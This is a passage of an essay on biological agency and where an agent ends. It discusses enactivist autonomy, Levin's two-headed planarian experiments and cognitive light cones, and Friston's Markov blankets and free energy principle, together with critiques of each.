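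The definition of autonomy separates the bubble from the pond, because the bubble and the insect sustain each other. The insect would suffocate under water without the bubble, and the bubble would not stay in place without the insect's hairs or refill without its breathing. The insect also needs the oxygen in the pond, but that oxygen would be there without the insect. For the same reason, the sugar is not part of the bacterium, although the cell's swimming affects how much sugar it meets and the sugar affects how the cell swims. Bateson's loop would include both the cell and the sugar, just as it would include the axe when a man fells a tree, even though the axe can last for years without him.

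Di Paolo uses this difference to criticise the argument that an object belongs to a cognitive system whenever it plays an active causal role in what the system does. He objects that, without some further measure of relevance, this argument sets no limit on which causes count as part of the system. A person needs oxygen to solve a mathematical problem, but nobody thinks the oxygen in the room is part of the person's mind.

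Mutual dependence is a better criterion than causal influence, but it may still include too much. A beaver depends on its pond, and the dam that holds the pond would fall apart without the beaver's repairs. A farmer eats wheat that would not survive without the farmer. If the bubble is part of the insect, it is not obvious why the dam isn't part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that regularly depend on an agent belong to it, but do not answer. One could exclude the dam because only the beaver makes repairs, but the bubble does not regulate anything either, so the same reasoning would put it outside the agent even if it is part of the living system.

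Di Paolo can accept that result because he denies that an organism and a thinking agent must occupy the same space. He holds that cognition is a relation between a system and its world, and that it makes no sense to ask where it is. This view avoids a dispute over the bubble, but it also means the example gives only limited support to the idea of an extended agent.

### From survival to the goals people have

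A bacterium's goal, if it has one of its own, is to keep itself going, but people want many things that do nothing for their survival. A hunger striker may risk death for a cause. Pacific salmon also act against their own survival when they stop eating, swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. Di Paolo acknowledges that metabolic needs don't determine many of the norms that guide behaviour.

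Enactivists reply that metabolism is only one kind of autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that behaviour can also be guided by the need to maintain habits and a coherent way of acting. Later writers call the resulting autonomy sensorimotor autonomy. Running every evening makes it easier to go out the next evening, and a runner who stops for a few months may lose the habit. Habits also support one another, as when an evening run helps a person sleep well, which makes it easier to get up early. A network of such habits can be closed and precarious in the same sense as a cell's chemistry, so a threat to it can matter to the person even when their life is not at risk.

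Researchers have simulated simple robots in which each movement makes a similar movement more likely in similar circumstances, so some patterns of behaviour maintain themselves and others fade. These models show the idea is coherent. They also complicate the boundary test, because the system that maintains itself is the pattern of behaviour, and the robot's body would survive without it.

Habits bring norms closer to human life, but a person's habits do not always match their goals. Bateson's alcoholic has a well-established habit of drinking, and he wants to stop. If his norms came from whatever habits sustain themselves, drinking would be a success. A defender can reply that drinking may destroy other habits in the wider network, such as those that make up his work and his marriage. This is often true, but it doesn't cover someone who decides to give up a comfortable and coherent way of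 life because they have come to think it is wrong. Barandiaran is suitably cautious, writing that protocells, bacteria and plants are far from having genuine intentions and leaving a detailed account of human freedom for elsewhere.

### Can agency be measured?

A biologist may wonder what the word "agent" adds to the facts about receptors, tags and flagella. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite them for the worry that agency is often an intuitive label for behaviour that biologists do not yet understand, and that no experiment could refute it. This is a serious challenge on the test of use, because we can explain why *E. coli* gathers around sugar, and predict how quickly, without calling it an agent.

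Two formal theories from 2026 try to make the concept more precise. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a model of how a cell fabricates its components and assembles them into working machinery. They add time to it, because the structures that control a cell's reactions act, decay and need replacing at different speeds. By removing particular relations from the model, they separate four properties that other writers often run together:

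- Autonomy is the internal regeneration of the structures that constrain the system's processes.
- Goal-directedness is maintenance that favours the system's continued viability.
- Agency begins when the system changes its interaction with its environment in anticipation of possible futures.
- Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild the very variables and norms that define what the system needs.

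They propose to measure these properties through a provisional profile of signatures, and a system could have some signatures but lack others. One is semantic closure, which a cell has if symbols such as its genes help to build the machinery that interprets them. Others concern whether the system anticipates, whether it changes the opportunities for action in its surroundings, and whether it acquires skills, with a correction for viability. When *E. coli* keeps swimming in the same direction because sugar has been increasing, this helps the cell only if the increase continues, so the run resembles a bet on the future. But the receptors compare only the present with the past, and a useful measure would need a criterion for whether that counts as anticipation.

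The other theory concerns agents more like humans. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) separate the question of how an act begins from the question of who draws the agent's boundary. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the strong sense at issue in debates about free will. *E. coli* clearly reaches the first level, while the hunger striker seems to need at least the third.

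A large-scale state normally cannot change unless something small changes with it, so it is hard to see how the large-scale state could come first and cause the small-scale change. The temperature of a gas, for instance, cannot rise while its molecules move exactly as before. To address this, Ohmura and colleagues combine several large-scale descriptions and let the sequence that selects among the combinations follow its own laws. A change in the sequence sets a new target, and feedback then moves the body towards it. To test the model, researchers would have to find such a target in a real system and show that it changes before the movement does. Correlations would not be enough, since Ohmura and colleagues hold that data alone cannot reveal a causal mechanism. And if neurons in the brain store the sequence, it may seem independent only because the model left those neurons out.

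Ohmura and colleagues also report Simon McGregor's objection that the three conditions of 2009 are hard to express mathematically. McGregor prefers to describe agents from outside, using Dennett's intentional stance. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. An experiment on the bacterium could show the difference. Researchers would change what a sugar does for the cell while keeping its effect on the receptors the same. An observer who expects the cell to seek what is good for it would predict a change in its swimming. Adler's mutants, which kept swimming towards a sugar they could not digest, show that this prediction can fail. If the swimming does change, the cell's behaviour is sensitive to its own upkeep, as the enactive account requires. DiFrisco and Gawne could still say in that case that biologists have merely discovered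 another sensor.

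## A flatworm that regrows its head: goals at several levels of one body

If a single cell can be an agent, an animal may be an agent made of agents. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks bodies are organised this way, with cells, tissues and whole animals each pursuing goals at their own scale. In his view, the larger goals do not belong to any of the parts. His best-known evidence comes from planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a complete body from a fragment.

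### Selves, light cones and persuadability

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, defines a self by its ability to pursue goals. He uses "goal" much as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did, to mean the state, or set point, that a feedback system works to bring about.

A system's cognitive light cone, in Levin's term, is the largest scale in space and time of the goals it can pursue. In physics, a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach. Levin's version contains the events a system can try to influence, so it depends on the size of the system's goals rather than the range of its senses. A bacterium can respond only to what is happening close by and within a few seconds. A rat remembers more and plans a little, but it cannot care what will happen in the next town in two months. A person can work to affect the state of the planet after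 their own death.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds two more marks of a self. A self owns memories that combine the experiences of its different parts, and it is what rewards and punishments act on. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell has both experiences.

Levin also places systems on a continuum of persuadability, according to which method changes their behaviour most efficiently. A mechanical clock has to have its parts altered, while a thermostat needs only a new setting. A dog responds to training, and a good argument may change a person's mind. Levin's example is teaching a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from those of martial arts. In principle one could control its neurons one by one, but it is far easier to reward the bird for correct choices,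 which requires no knowledge of how its brain works.

The light cone has trouble with the boundary test. Levin holds that the scale of an agent's goals marks out the self. But someone campaigning to save the Antarctic ice has a goal that extends to Antarctica, though she herself does not. Two campaigners may also have exactly the same goal and still be two agents. The cone measures how far an agent's concerns reach, so we need another criterion to identify which system has those concerns.

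Gap junctions are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell to the next. Cells joined this way share signals, so each can respond to events that happened to its neighbours. Levin suggests that in a body, opening these channels widens the boundary of a self and closing them shrinks it. The planarian experiments interfere with these channels.

### Two heads in plain water

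A planarian trunk with its head and tail cut off normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Cells at a wound therefore need information about the rest of the body. Nogi and Levin (2005) reasoned that a wound could safely make a head if it received a signal that there was a tail at the other end, and they proposed that gap junctions carry such signals. The idea that electricity helps to set the worm's axis is older. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* reports that in the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams controlled which end of a fragment became the head by applying electrical signals.

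In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, working in Levin's laboratory, cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. They then moved the trunks to spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut. Of nearly 600 trunks, 25 per cent had grown a head at each end and 72 per cent looked normal. The rest had no eyes and an irregular shape.

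To test whether the drug had failed to affect the normal-looking worms, Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the first cut. Untreated trunks of this size always regrow a single head, but 23 per cent of these worms grew two.

| Worms before cutting | Liquid after cutting | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% grew two heads |
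| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Ion-pump blocker | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Ion-pump blocker | 102 | 34% grew one head |

When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again in later rounds, about a quarter grew a second head each time. Each normal-looking worm therefore seems to have roughly a one-in-four chance of growing a second head whenever someone cuts it. If instead about a quarter of the worms had been altered and certain to grow a second head, and the others unaffected, the second cut would have exposed all the altered worms and a third would have produced no more. At one-in-four odds, about 24 per cent of a group would still look normal after five rounds (0.75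 to the fifth power).

Octanol affects more than gap junctions, but the two-headed worms are probably not the result of a side effect, because silencing the genes for three gap-junction proteins also produces them. Octanol does not change the worm's gene sequences, as *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports, and it leaves the tissues within a day.

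Durant and colleagues compared the normal-looking treated worms with untreated ones to find out what had changed. They found no difference in several genes that are active in heads or tails, or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. In an untreated worm, cells at the head end are depolarised compared with those at the tail, which means that their insides are less negative relative to the outside. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that the treated worms had a second depolarised region near the tail. However, the dye only reaches the outer layers of the body, and the researchers concentrated on worms that went on to grow a second head, so it is unclear how well the pattern predicts which worms will grow one.

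The ion-pump blocker provides better evidence because it changes the voltage directly, making cells more negative inside. About a third of the two-headed worms that received the drug regrew a single head, and those worms kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting without it.

### What a stored shape explains

Levin interprets these results as the rewriting of a memory. On his account, the worm's body stores a target shape, and regrowth stops when the body reaches it. This explains why members of one clone regrow different bodies, why the difference outlasts the drug, and why a worm can carry it while looking normal, none of which a list of the worm's genes can explain.

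A list of genes is a weak alternative explanation, though. Biologists who study regeneration ask where each gene is active, and the same genes can settle into different patterns of activity. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* summarises the standard account, in which signals from a family of proteins called Wnt mark the rear of the worm, and other proteins inhibit those signals at a wound where a head must regrow.

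Durant and colleagues expect voltage to act together with such circuits, but they argue that the Wnt models of the time could not explain why the two-headed form persists or why a change in voltage can reverse it. They also showed that blocking gap junctions can undo a tail identity that gene activity seems to have already established. They let ten trunks regenerate in water for two days, long enough for a tail gene to become active at the rear, and then blocked the junctions with octanol for three days. The gene's activity had disappeared in three of the worms and weakened in another three.

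A mechanical explanation may still be enough. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, another study from Levin's laboratory, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model in which the body transports signalling molecules in a particular direction. The model predicts what fraction of fragments will grow a misplaced head or tail, and it correctly predicted the results of cuts nobody had tried before. It describes molecules and their movement, without reference to what the worm is trying to build.

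The phrase "target shape" also suits some of the worms better than others. The two-headed worms regrow two heads every time in plain water, so it makes sense to say they store a two-headed shape. The normal-looking treated worms regrow one head only about three times in four, so if they store a target, it is hard to say which of the two shapes it is. It would be more accurate to say they store a tendency.

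### From a regular result to a goal

A system can return to a set form without having a goal. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, but nobody thinks that is the marble's goal. A surface with two hollows would even reproduce part of the planarian result, because the marble would stay in one hollow until a hard enough push moved it to the other.

For Levin, a state that a system settles into counts as a goal only if the system spends energy to reach it, can reach it from different starting points, and keeps working towards it when something interferes. Levin and Resnik (2026) use this standard in *Mind Everywhere* to count a thermostat, but not a lump of granite, as an agent.

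The best evidence that tissues meet this standard comes from cells that reach the usual result by an unusual route. Levin and his colleagues produced tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. Most still grew into frogs with largely normal faces. The organs moved along paths they never take in normal development, and sometimes went too far and moved back. Eight to ten cells normally surround each kidney tubule in a newt. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer cells formed a tubule of the same width, and a single very large cell could form one by bending round on itself. If the cells had followed a rigid sequence of steps, the frogs' faces would have been misshapen and the newts' tubules wider.

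These examples make a good case that tissues correct errors, but they do not establish what counts as an error. Levin holds that octanol rewrites the worm's set point, so a two-headed worm has reached its target shape. But if a tissue's goal is whatever shape it reliably returns to, it can never reliably pursue the wrong shape. Di Paolo derives an organism's norms from what keeps it alive, so he could ask whether a second head helps or harms the worm. That question concerns the whole worm, though, and a piece of its tissue may have no interests of its own.

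Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which parts of a body could have goals. They imagine moving something to a random place within its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and, where relevant, reproduce. A human gene would fail, because a cell copies it only as part of a larger structure. Many kinds of cell would survive for a while, and some would divide. Most tissues and organs would die unless a surgeon connected them to a blood supply. Whole organisms usually pass the test, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move.

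The test is deliberately crude and identifies only candidates for having goals. Its result also depends on what counts as the normal environment. A newborn kitten would die if left far from its mother, though it is surely a better candidate than a kidney. Still, the test raises a problem for Levin's use of the worms. A trunk fragment passes easily because it regrows in a dish of water, but a fragment that can live by itself is a small animal and no longer part of one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for goals in the animal than for separate goals in its tissues.

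### Real goals and useful fictions

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between literal and heuristic talk of agents in biology. Someone who calls a thing an agent literally means that it has goals, while someone who does so heuristically treats it as if it had goals because this helps to explain or predict what it does, as when a biologist says that a gene "wants" to make more copies of itself. Okasha also connects treating an organism as an agent with unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work towards the same end. *How many ways can you die?* explains that he accepts this unity sometimes breaks down, because some traits are neutral and others benefit something smaller than the organism, such as a gene.

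There is a strong case that Levin's view is useful for finding new experiments. Other researchers had counted normal-looking worms as ones on which the treatment had not worked. Durant and colleagues thought of the body as storing a pattern, which gave them a reason to cut those worms again. Levin and Resnik stress this kind of success. They accept that chemistry underlies everything cells do, but argue that the mechanism is easy to find after a discovery, and that thinking about goals led to the discovery. This is a good reason to keep using the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is true, because false ideas can also lead to fruitful experiments.

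Levin rejects the choice between literal and heuristic talk of goals. He argues that minds evolved gradually and that engineers can now combine robots with living cells in any proportion, so there is no point at which "as if" goals become real ones. He thinks the right description of a system is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Levin and Resnik cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment caused a frog to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. The cells did most of the rebuilding themselves, so the researchers did not have to direct them at each step.

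Levin's approach is largely Dennett's intentional stance, and he calls it a variant of that stance himself. He adds an emphasis on intervention. A description has to help somebody change what the system does, so researchers can compare rival descriptions in the laboratory. That makes the stance more useful to biologists, but whether a system has agency still depends on the observer. Levin and Resnik accept this, although they also say that observers can be wrong about where there is agency. Observers could at least be wrong about which method of changing a system works best. Bourrat and Barron make the fair complaint that it is often unclear whether Levin means his language of goals literally.

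Ease of control is also a doubtful guide to goals. A single match can burn down a forest, though burning down was not the forest's goal. Levin could reply that a fire does not correct its course when something interferes with it. But then the evidence for a goal is error correction, and the small effort shows only that someone has found a good place to intervene. The most efficient method also depends on what one wants to achieve. Locking up the drinks may be the surest way to keep one of Bateson's alcoholics sober for an evening, but it does not make him less capable of listening to reasons.

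Others draw the line much higher than Levin does, and there is little agreement about what counts as an agent. *Biological Agency* restricts agents to conscious organisms that try to improve their situation, which excludes thermostats and, in its view, mosquitoes. Bourrat and Barron advise separating the question of whether a system could have goals from the question of whether it helps to describe it as having them. Explanations in terms of goals are shorter and can suggest how something works, but they can leave out important details.

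### When the levels disagree

Nested agents can have conflicting goals. Levin extends this even to the past and future selves of one person. Someone who wants to be healthier may lock the refrigerator at night and put the key where their midnight self will be too lazy to look for it. A conflict could also arise inside a single cell. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves from one part of the genome to another. Some carry instructions for all the machinery they need, so Bourrat and Barron count these, unlike ordinary genes, as candidates for having goals. If they do have goals, these could conflict with the cell's, because their copying need not help it.

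Levin's most important example is cancer. He suggests that cells connected to their neighbours help pursue goals at the scale of an organ. A cell that loses those connections, in his view, goes back to the goals of a single cell, such as surviving and dividing. Its light cone shrinks, and the rest of the body becomes part of its surroundings.

The supporting experiments used frog embryos with oncogenes, which are genes that can cause tumours. Brook Chernet and Levin reported in 2014 that the voltage of cells far from where an oncogene acted influenced whether tumours formed. The following year, with Chris Fields, they reported that signals through gap junctions also influenced tumour formation at long range. These results indicate that an oncogene does not by itself determine whether a tumour develops.

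These findings fit Levin's theory, but they also fit the simpler view that healthy tissue sends signals that restrain growth, and that tumours form when these signals fail. The idea of a shared goal would explain more than the simpler view if reconnected tumour cells not only stopped dividing but also resumed building the organ they came from.

In frogs, certain treatments make normal pigment cells behave like melanoma, a cancer of those cells. Levin notes that chance determines which animals are affected, but that within one animal all the pigment cells convert together. He presents this as a joint decision by the cells. But the cells stay coordinated with one another as they depart from the body's normal plan, so cancer cannot simply be a loss of coordination. Levin could say that the pigment cells have left the larger self as a group, but that would mean cells can be connected to one another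 without sharing the body's goal.

Thinking in levels also gives people a choice about where to intervene. A doctor can try to kill tumour cells or to restore the signals that normally restrain them. Someone who wanted to give a planarian a second head could try to direct thousands of cells, or disturb the voltage pattern and let the cells build the head. This is a practical advantage, but it does not require an agent at each level. An engineer can also choose between repairing a steam engine's valve and changing its governor's setting.

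Conflict is stronger evidence for nested agents than a choice of interventions, because two things can have conflicting goals only if both have goals. The case is most convincing for cells and whole animals, which maintain themselves and so come closest to meeting the enactive conditions for agency. It is weaker for the tissues and organs in between. A transplanted liver dies unless a surgeon connects it to the new body's blood vessels, whereas some tumour cells can travel through the blood, settle in a distant organ and multiply there.

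## A simulated soup of particles: drawing an agent's boundary with statistics

A cell and the animal it belongs to may both have goals, but we can't tell where either of them ends from the scale of those goals. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses statistics to look for the boundary. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles and computed a boundary around some of them. He concluded that lifelike behaviour is almost inevitable wherever things influence only their neighbours.

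The soup contains 128 particles, which one can think of as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three changing quantities that represent its chemical or electrical state. A particle's chemistry responds to the average chemistry of its neighbours. Particles that come very close repel each other strongly, while neighbours with similar chemistry attract each other weakly. Friction slows all the particles, random disturbances jostle them, and a steady pull draws them towards the centre. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the chemistry of the others.

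He let the soup run for 2,048 simulated seconds. Typically the particles first flew apart, then fell back into a cluster whose particles kept moving. The particles that could not influence others drifted to its edge.

### What a Markov blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for use in statistical models. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If we know the state of the blanket, *b*, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and the reverse:

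*p*(internal, external | *b*) = *p*(internal | *b*) × *p*(external | *b*)

A Markov blanket is like the letters between an office and its customers when they communicate only by post. Someone who has read every letter in both directions can learn nothing more about the customers by searching the office.

Friston divides the blanket into two parts. The *sensory* states, like incoming letters, carry the outside's influence to the inside. The *active* states, like outgoing letters, carry the inside's influence to the outside. The inside has no direct effect on the sensory states, and the outside has none on the active states.

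In a network of causes, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket includes these other causes because two unrelated causes become informative about each other once we know their shared effect. For example, if the grass is wet and it has not rained, someone probably used the sprinkler.

To find a blanket in the soup, Friston recorded which particles came close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds. He scored each particle by how strongly it belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and defined the eight highest-scoring particles as internal. The blanket consisted of the causes of these eight, their effects, and the other causes of those effects. It contained 38 particles, and the remaining 82 were outside.

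The result looks rather like a cell. The eight internal particles sit close together, surrounded by active particles that support a layer of sensory ones. However, Friston chose the number eight rather than deriving it from the simulation, and a different number could have given a different blanket. We should also expect the blanket to surround the internal particles, because the particles interact only with others nearby.

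### Prediction and damage in the soup

Friston then asked whether the inside carried information about the outside. He summarised the chemistry of the internal particles and tested how closely it was related to the movement of each external particle. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five external particles had a stronger relation to the inside than any particle in the reversed data, and the best-predicted particle was the one furthest away.

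The internal chemistry seemed to change before one of the movements it predicted, but this is poor evidence of anticipation because Friston's summary combined readings from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment. He also raised the possibility that the internal states cause the external movements instead of predicting them.

Friston compared the soup with two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. The physicist Christiaan Huygens saw such clocks fall into step because tiny movements passed along the beam. One clock's position then predicts the other's, but we would not normally say that either clock has a belief about the other. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* similarly argues that what Friston calls inference in the soup is a natural consequence of ordinary physical interactions.

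In a last test, Friston damaged the group by preventing its internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. An undamaged group kept its arrangement for another 512 seconds. Each kind of damage broke it up, and when he damaged the internal particles, they migrated out through the blanket. Friston took this as a simple form of autopoiesis, or self-production, although no particle in the soup makes another. The particles attract each other when their chemistry is similar, so cutting their chemical links weakens the attraction that holds the group together. The test shows that the group depends on its members' interactions, which is also true of a convection cell.

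### The free energy principle

Friston's explanation of the soup rests on his free energy principle, which begins with the observation that anything that lasts must keep returning to a limited range of states. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so wet sensations are probable for it and dry ones improbable. The *surprise* of a sensory state *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when the state is improbable. Surprise in this technical sense doesn't require the fish to feel anything.

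The inside of the fish has no direct contact with the outside. Since the two are connected through the blanket, though, an observer can treat each internal state as if it encoded a guess, *q*, about what is outside. Free energy adds the error in this guess to the surprise:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*(*q*, best guess given *s*)

*D* measures how far *q* is from the guess that follows from probability theory. It can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

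Suppose a fish is in water 90 per cent of the time. A sensor in its skin reads "wet" 90 per cent of the time in water and 20 per cent of the time in air.

| Reading | Guess that it is in water | Surprise | Error in guess | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50% | 0.19 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Wet | 98% (best guess) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Dry | 53% (best guess) | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

When the sensor reads "wet", the fish can reduce its free energy by improving its guess, which Friston identifies with perception. When the sensor reads "dry", even the best guess leaves free energy at 1.77, so the fish has to act by returning to where wet readings are usual. According to the principle, anything that lasts and has a blanket will *appear* to both perceive and act in this way.

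Friston used to argue that living things must minimise free energy to survive. In 2013 he reversed the argument, claiming that whatever exists will appear to minimise free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the principle as almost tautological and accepts that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable. The paper compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which helps us simulate the path of a ball but does not tell anyone how to throw one.

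That is a fair defence of a mathematical framework, but it makes the principle a weak answer to the goal test, because the same description applies to anything that lasts. A stone stays within a narrow range of states for far longer than a fish does. Friston saw this difficulty and suggested that living things differ because they move among their states while returning to a limited number of them.

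### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, try to separate agents from other things that have blankets. They accept that Huygens's pendulums, with the beam as their blanket, are a very simple case of what Friston calls active inference, which they label "mere" active inference. They argue that an autonomous system needs the "adaptive" kind, which means it can compare what would happen under different actions and select one. For example, a creature that cannot swim has to avoid the edge of a river without first falling in.

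This distinction is sensible and resembles Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, but a blanket does not supply it. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *understanding agency through markov blankets*, one commenter objected that a rock has a clear boundary and outlasts most animals. Another replied that a hammer blow destroys a rock's boundary, while an injured person usually survives and recovers. This is a real difference in how the two respond to damage, but both had a blanket before the blow.

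Kirchhoff and colleagues also use blankets to explain how living systems nest. In a cluster of cells, each cell has an inside and a membrane. The outer cells touch the surroundings, and the inner cells touch only other cells, so the outer cells form a blanket for the inner ones. The cluster then has its own inside and boundary, both made of whole cells. Repeating this step leads from cells to organs, then to animals, and then to groups. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that a larger blanket is meaningful only if the slow behaviour of the whole constrains the faster behaviour of its parts. They acknowledge that their paper does not show that such nesting arises by itself.

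They even count the water boatman's air bubble as part of the insect's boundary, because the insect could not minimise free energy without it. By that reasoning, the oxygen in the pond would count too.

### Five tiles in a row

Nested blankets are very easy to find. Suppose someone lays five floor tiles, A to E, in a row. The first is black or white with equal probability, and each later tile has an 80 per cent chance of matching the one before it. The probability of any pattern of colours is then

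*p*(*a*) *p*(*b* | *a*) *p*(*c* | *b*) *p*(*d* | *c*) *p*(*e* | *d*)

If we have not seen B, learning that C is white lowers the probability that A is black from 50 to 32 per cent. If we know that B is black, A is black with a probability of 80 per cent, whatever the colours of C, D and E. Dividing the expression above by *p*(*b*) shows why, because it splits into one factor for A and another for the remaining tiles:

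*p*(*a*, *c*, *d*, *e* | *b*) = *p*(*a* | *b*) × *p*(*c*, *d*, *e* | *b*)

B therefore screens off A from the rest. The same calculation works one tile further along, and again one tile after that.

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, D, E |
| A, B | C | D, E |
| A, B, C | D | E |

If a blanket were enough to make an agent, this floor, which does nothing, would contain three agents, each inside the next. Starting from E gives three more. B and D together also form a blanket around C.

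Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that influence in a chain runs only one way, and they deny that such a system is autonomous. But influence can run both ways in a system with a blanket. Five unheated rooms in a row exchange heat in both directions, yet if we know how the middle room's temperature changes over time, we can learn nothing more about the rooms on one side from the rooms on the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues would still rightly deny that the rooms are agents, because rooms do not select among possible actions. But then the ability to select would be what distinguishes agents from other systems, and the blanket would contribute little.

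### Does the blanket confine the mind?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses blankets to argue against the extended view. In his account, the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement to the body. Someone who knew the states of this blanket and the brain's prior expectations could in principle predict what the system will do without knowing what lies beyond the blanket. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* concludes from this that the mind could never rule out that a demon was producing its sensations.

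Hohwy also argues that extending the mind multiplies agents. If a notebook is part of a person's mind and the person also perceives it, the notebook is inside one boundary and outside another. That would make two overlapping agents centred on one body. Hohwy accepts that tools can reduce surprise for a while, as when a hunter shoots a tiger. But he thinks the system that keeps itself going over the long run is most likely the ordinary organism.

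In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark, who had defended the extended mind in earlier work on tools, accepts that agents have blankets but denies that any agent has only one, or that it stays in place. A human body contains organs, cells and huge numbers of microbes, all with their own boundaries. Glasses help determine what evidence reaches the wearer's brain, but they become another object to look for when the wearer loses them.

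Clark's best example is the caterpillar. Most of its body breaks down inside the pupa, and it emerges as a butterfly that has different organs, eats different food and moves differently. The animal survives even though no single boundary lasts throughout. Clark concludes that we should identify a persisting agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries. He thinks people do something similar when they learn to use new tools.

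The caterpillar example is a strong objection to a fixed boundary, but it gives less support to an extended one. The butterfly develops from the caterpillar's own cells, and its genes control the change, whereas a pair of glasses comes from outside the body. Clark replies that learning is part of human biology too, so we should expect people to reorganise themselves around what they learn to use. That explains why tools can matter so much to what people do, but not why we should count the tools as parts of the people.

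Clark's own example shows why blankets can't provide this reason. In 2010 David Havas and his colleagues found that people read emotional sentences more slowly after Botox had stiffened their faces. Moving the face may be part of understanding the sentence, or it may only supply information to a process in the brain. One can draw a blanket that includes the face or one that excludes it. Clark concedes that restating the question in terms of blankets doesn't help answer it, and he lets the choice of boundary depend on the purposes of whoever is explaining the behaviour.

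On the boundary test, this puts Clark close to Bateson, who also let the limits of a mind vary with the question. Hohwy looks for a single boundary, but his two arguments lead to different ones. The blanket at the receptors and spinal cord excludes the arms and legs, while the organism that survives over the long run includes them.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object that Friston and his followers have changed the meaning of "Markov blanket". In Pearl's work, a blanket belongs to a statistical model and helps a researcher decide which variables to ignore. Later writers treat it as the real edge of an agent, but Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a result about a model does not by itself establish a boundary in the world.

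The tiles illustrate the danger. If a researcher never records the colour of B, the blanket of A in the remaining data is C, even though the floor has not changed.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between a useful device and a real boundary. This is plausible for a cell, because the membrane blocks most molecules and a model that puts the boundary there reflects that. But a biologist can show that this boundary is real by studying the membrane, and the statistics summarise what the membrane does.

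The division into sensory and active states does not settle the source test, because it works equally well in reverse. The office's outgoing post, for example, is its customers' incoming post. Swapping the inside and the outside turns every active state into a sensory one, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which side is the agent. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) suggests that a creature needs a representation of its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. Such a representation would distinguish an animal from a floor, but having one requires much more than a Markov blanket.

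*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) argues that few systems meet the principle's assumptions, even among simple ones. One reason is that a barrier between two things does not guarantee a blanket at any given moment. Suppose the weather outside warms or cools a wall, which then warms or cools a room. If the wall is at 15 degrees now and the room is at 18, the wall has probably been cooling, so it is probably cold outside. Even when we know the wall's current temperature, we can learn more about the weather from the room's temperature, because it also depends on how warm the wall was earlier.

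In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave raises a further problem about living things in particular. Organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so no fixed set of molecules forms their boundary for long. Friston used similar reasoning in 2013 to deny that a candle flame has a blanket, and a body also replaces its molecules, though more slowly than a flame.

### Looking for moving blankets

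Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to answer these objections. They start with the whole history of a system instead of its state at one moment. In the example of the wall, someone who knows every temperature the wall has had learns nothing more about the weather from the room, so the blanket is restored. They also let the boundary move by giving each small element a label (object, boundary or environment) that can change over time. An element cannot pass from object to environment without first belonging to the boundary.

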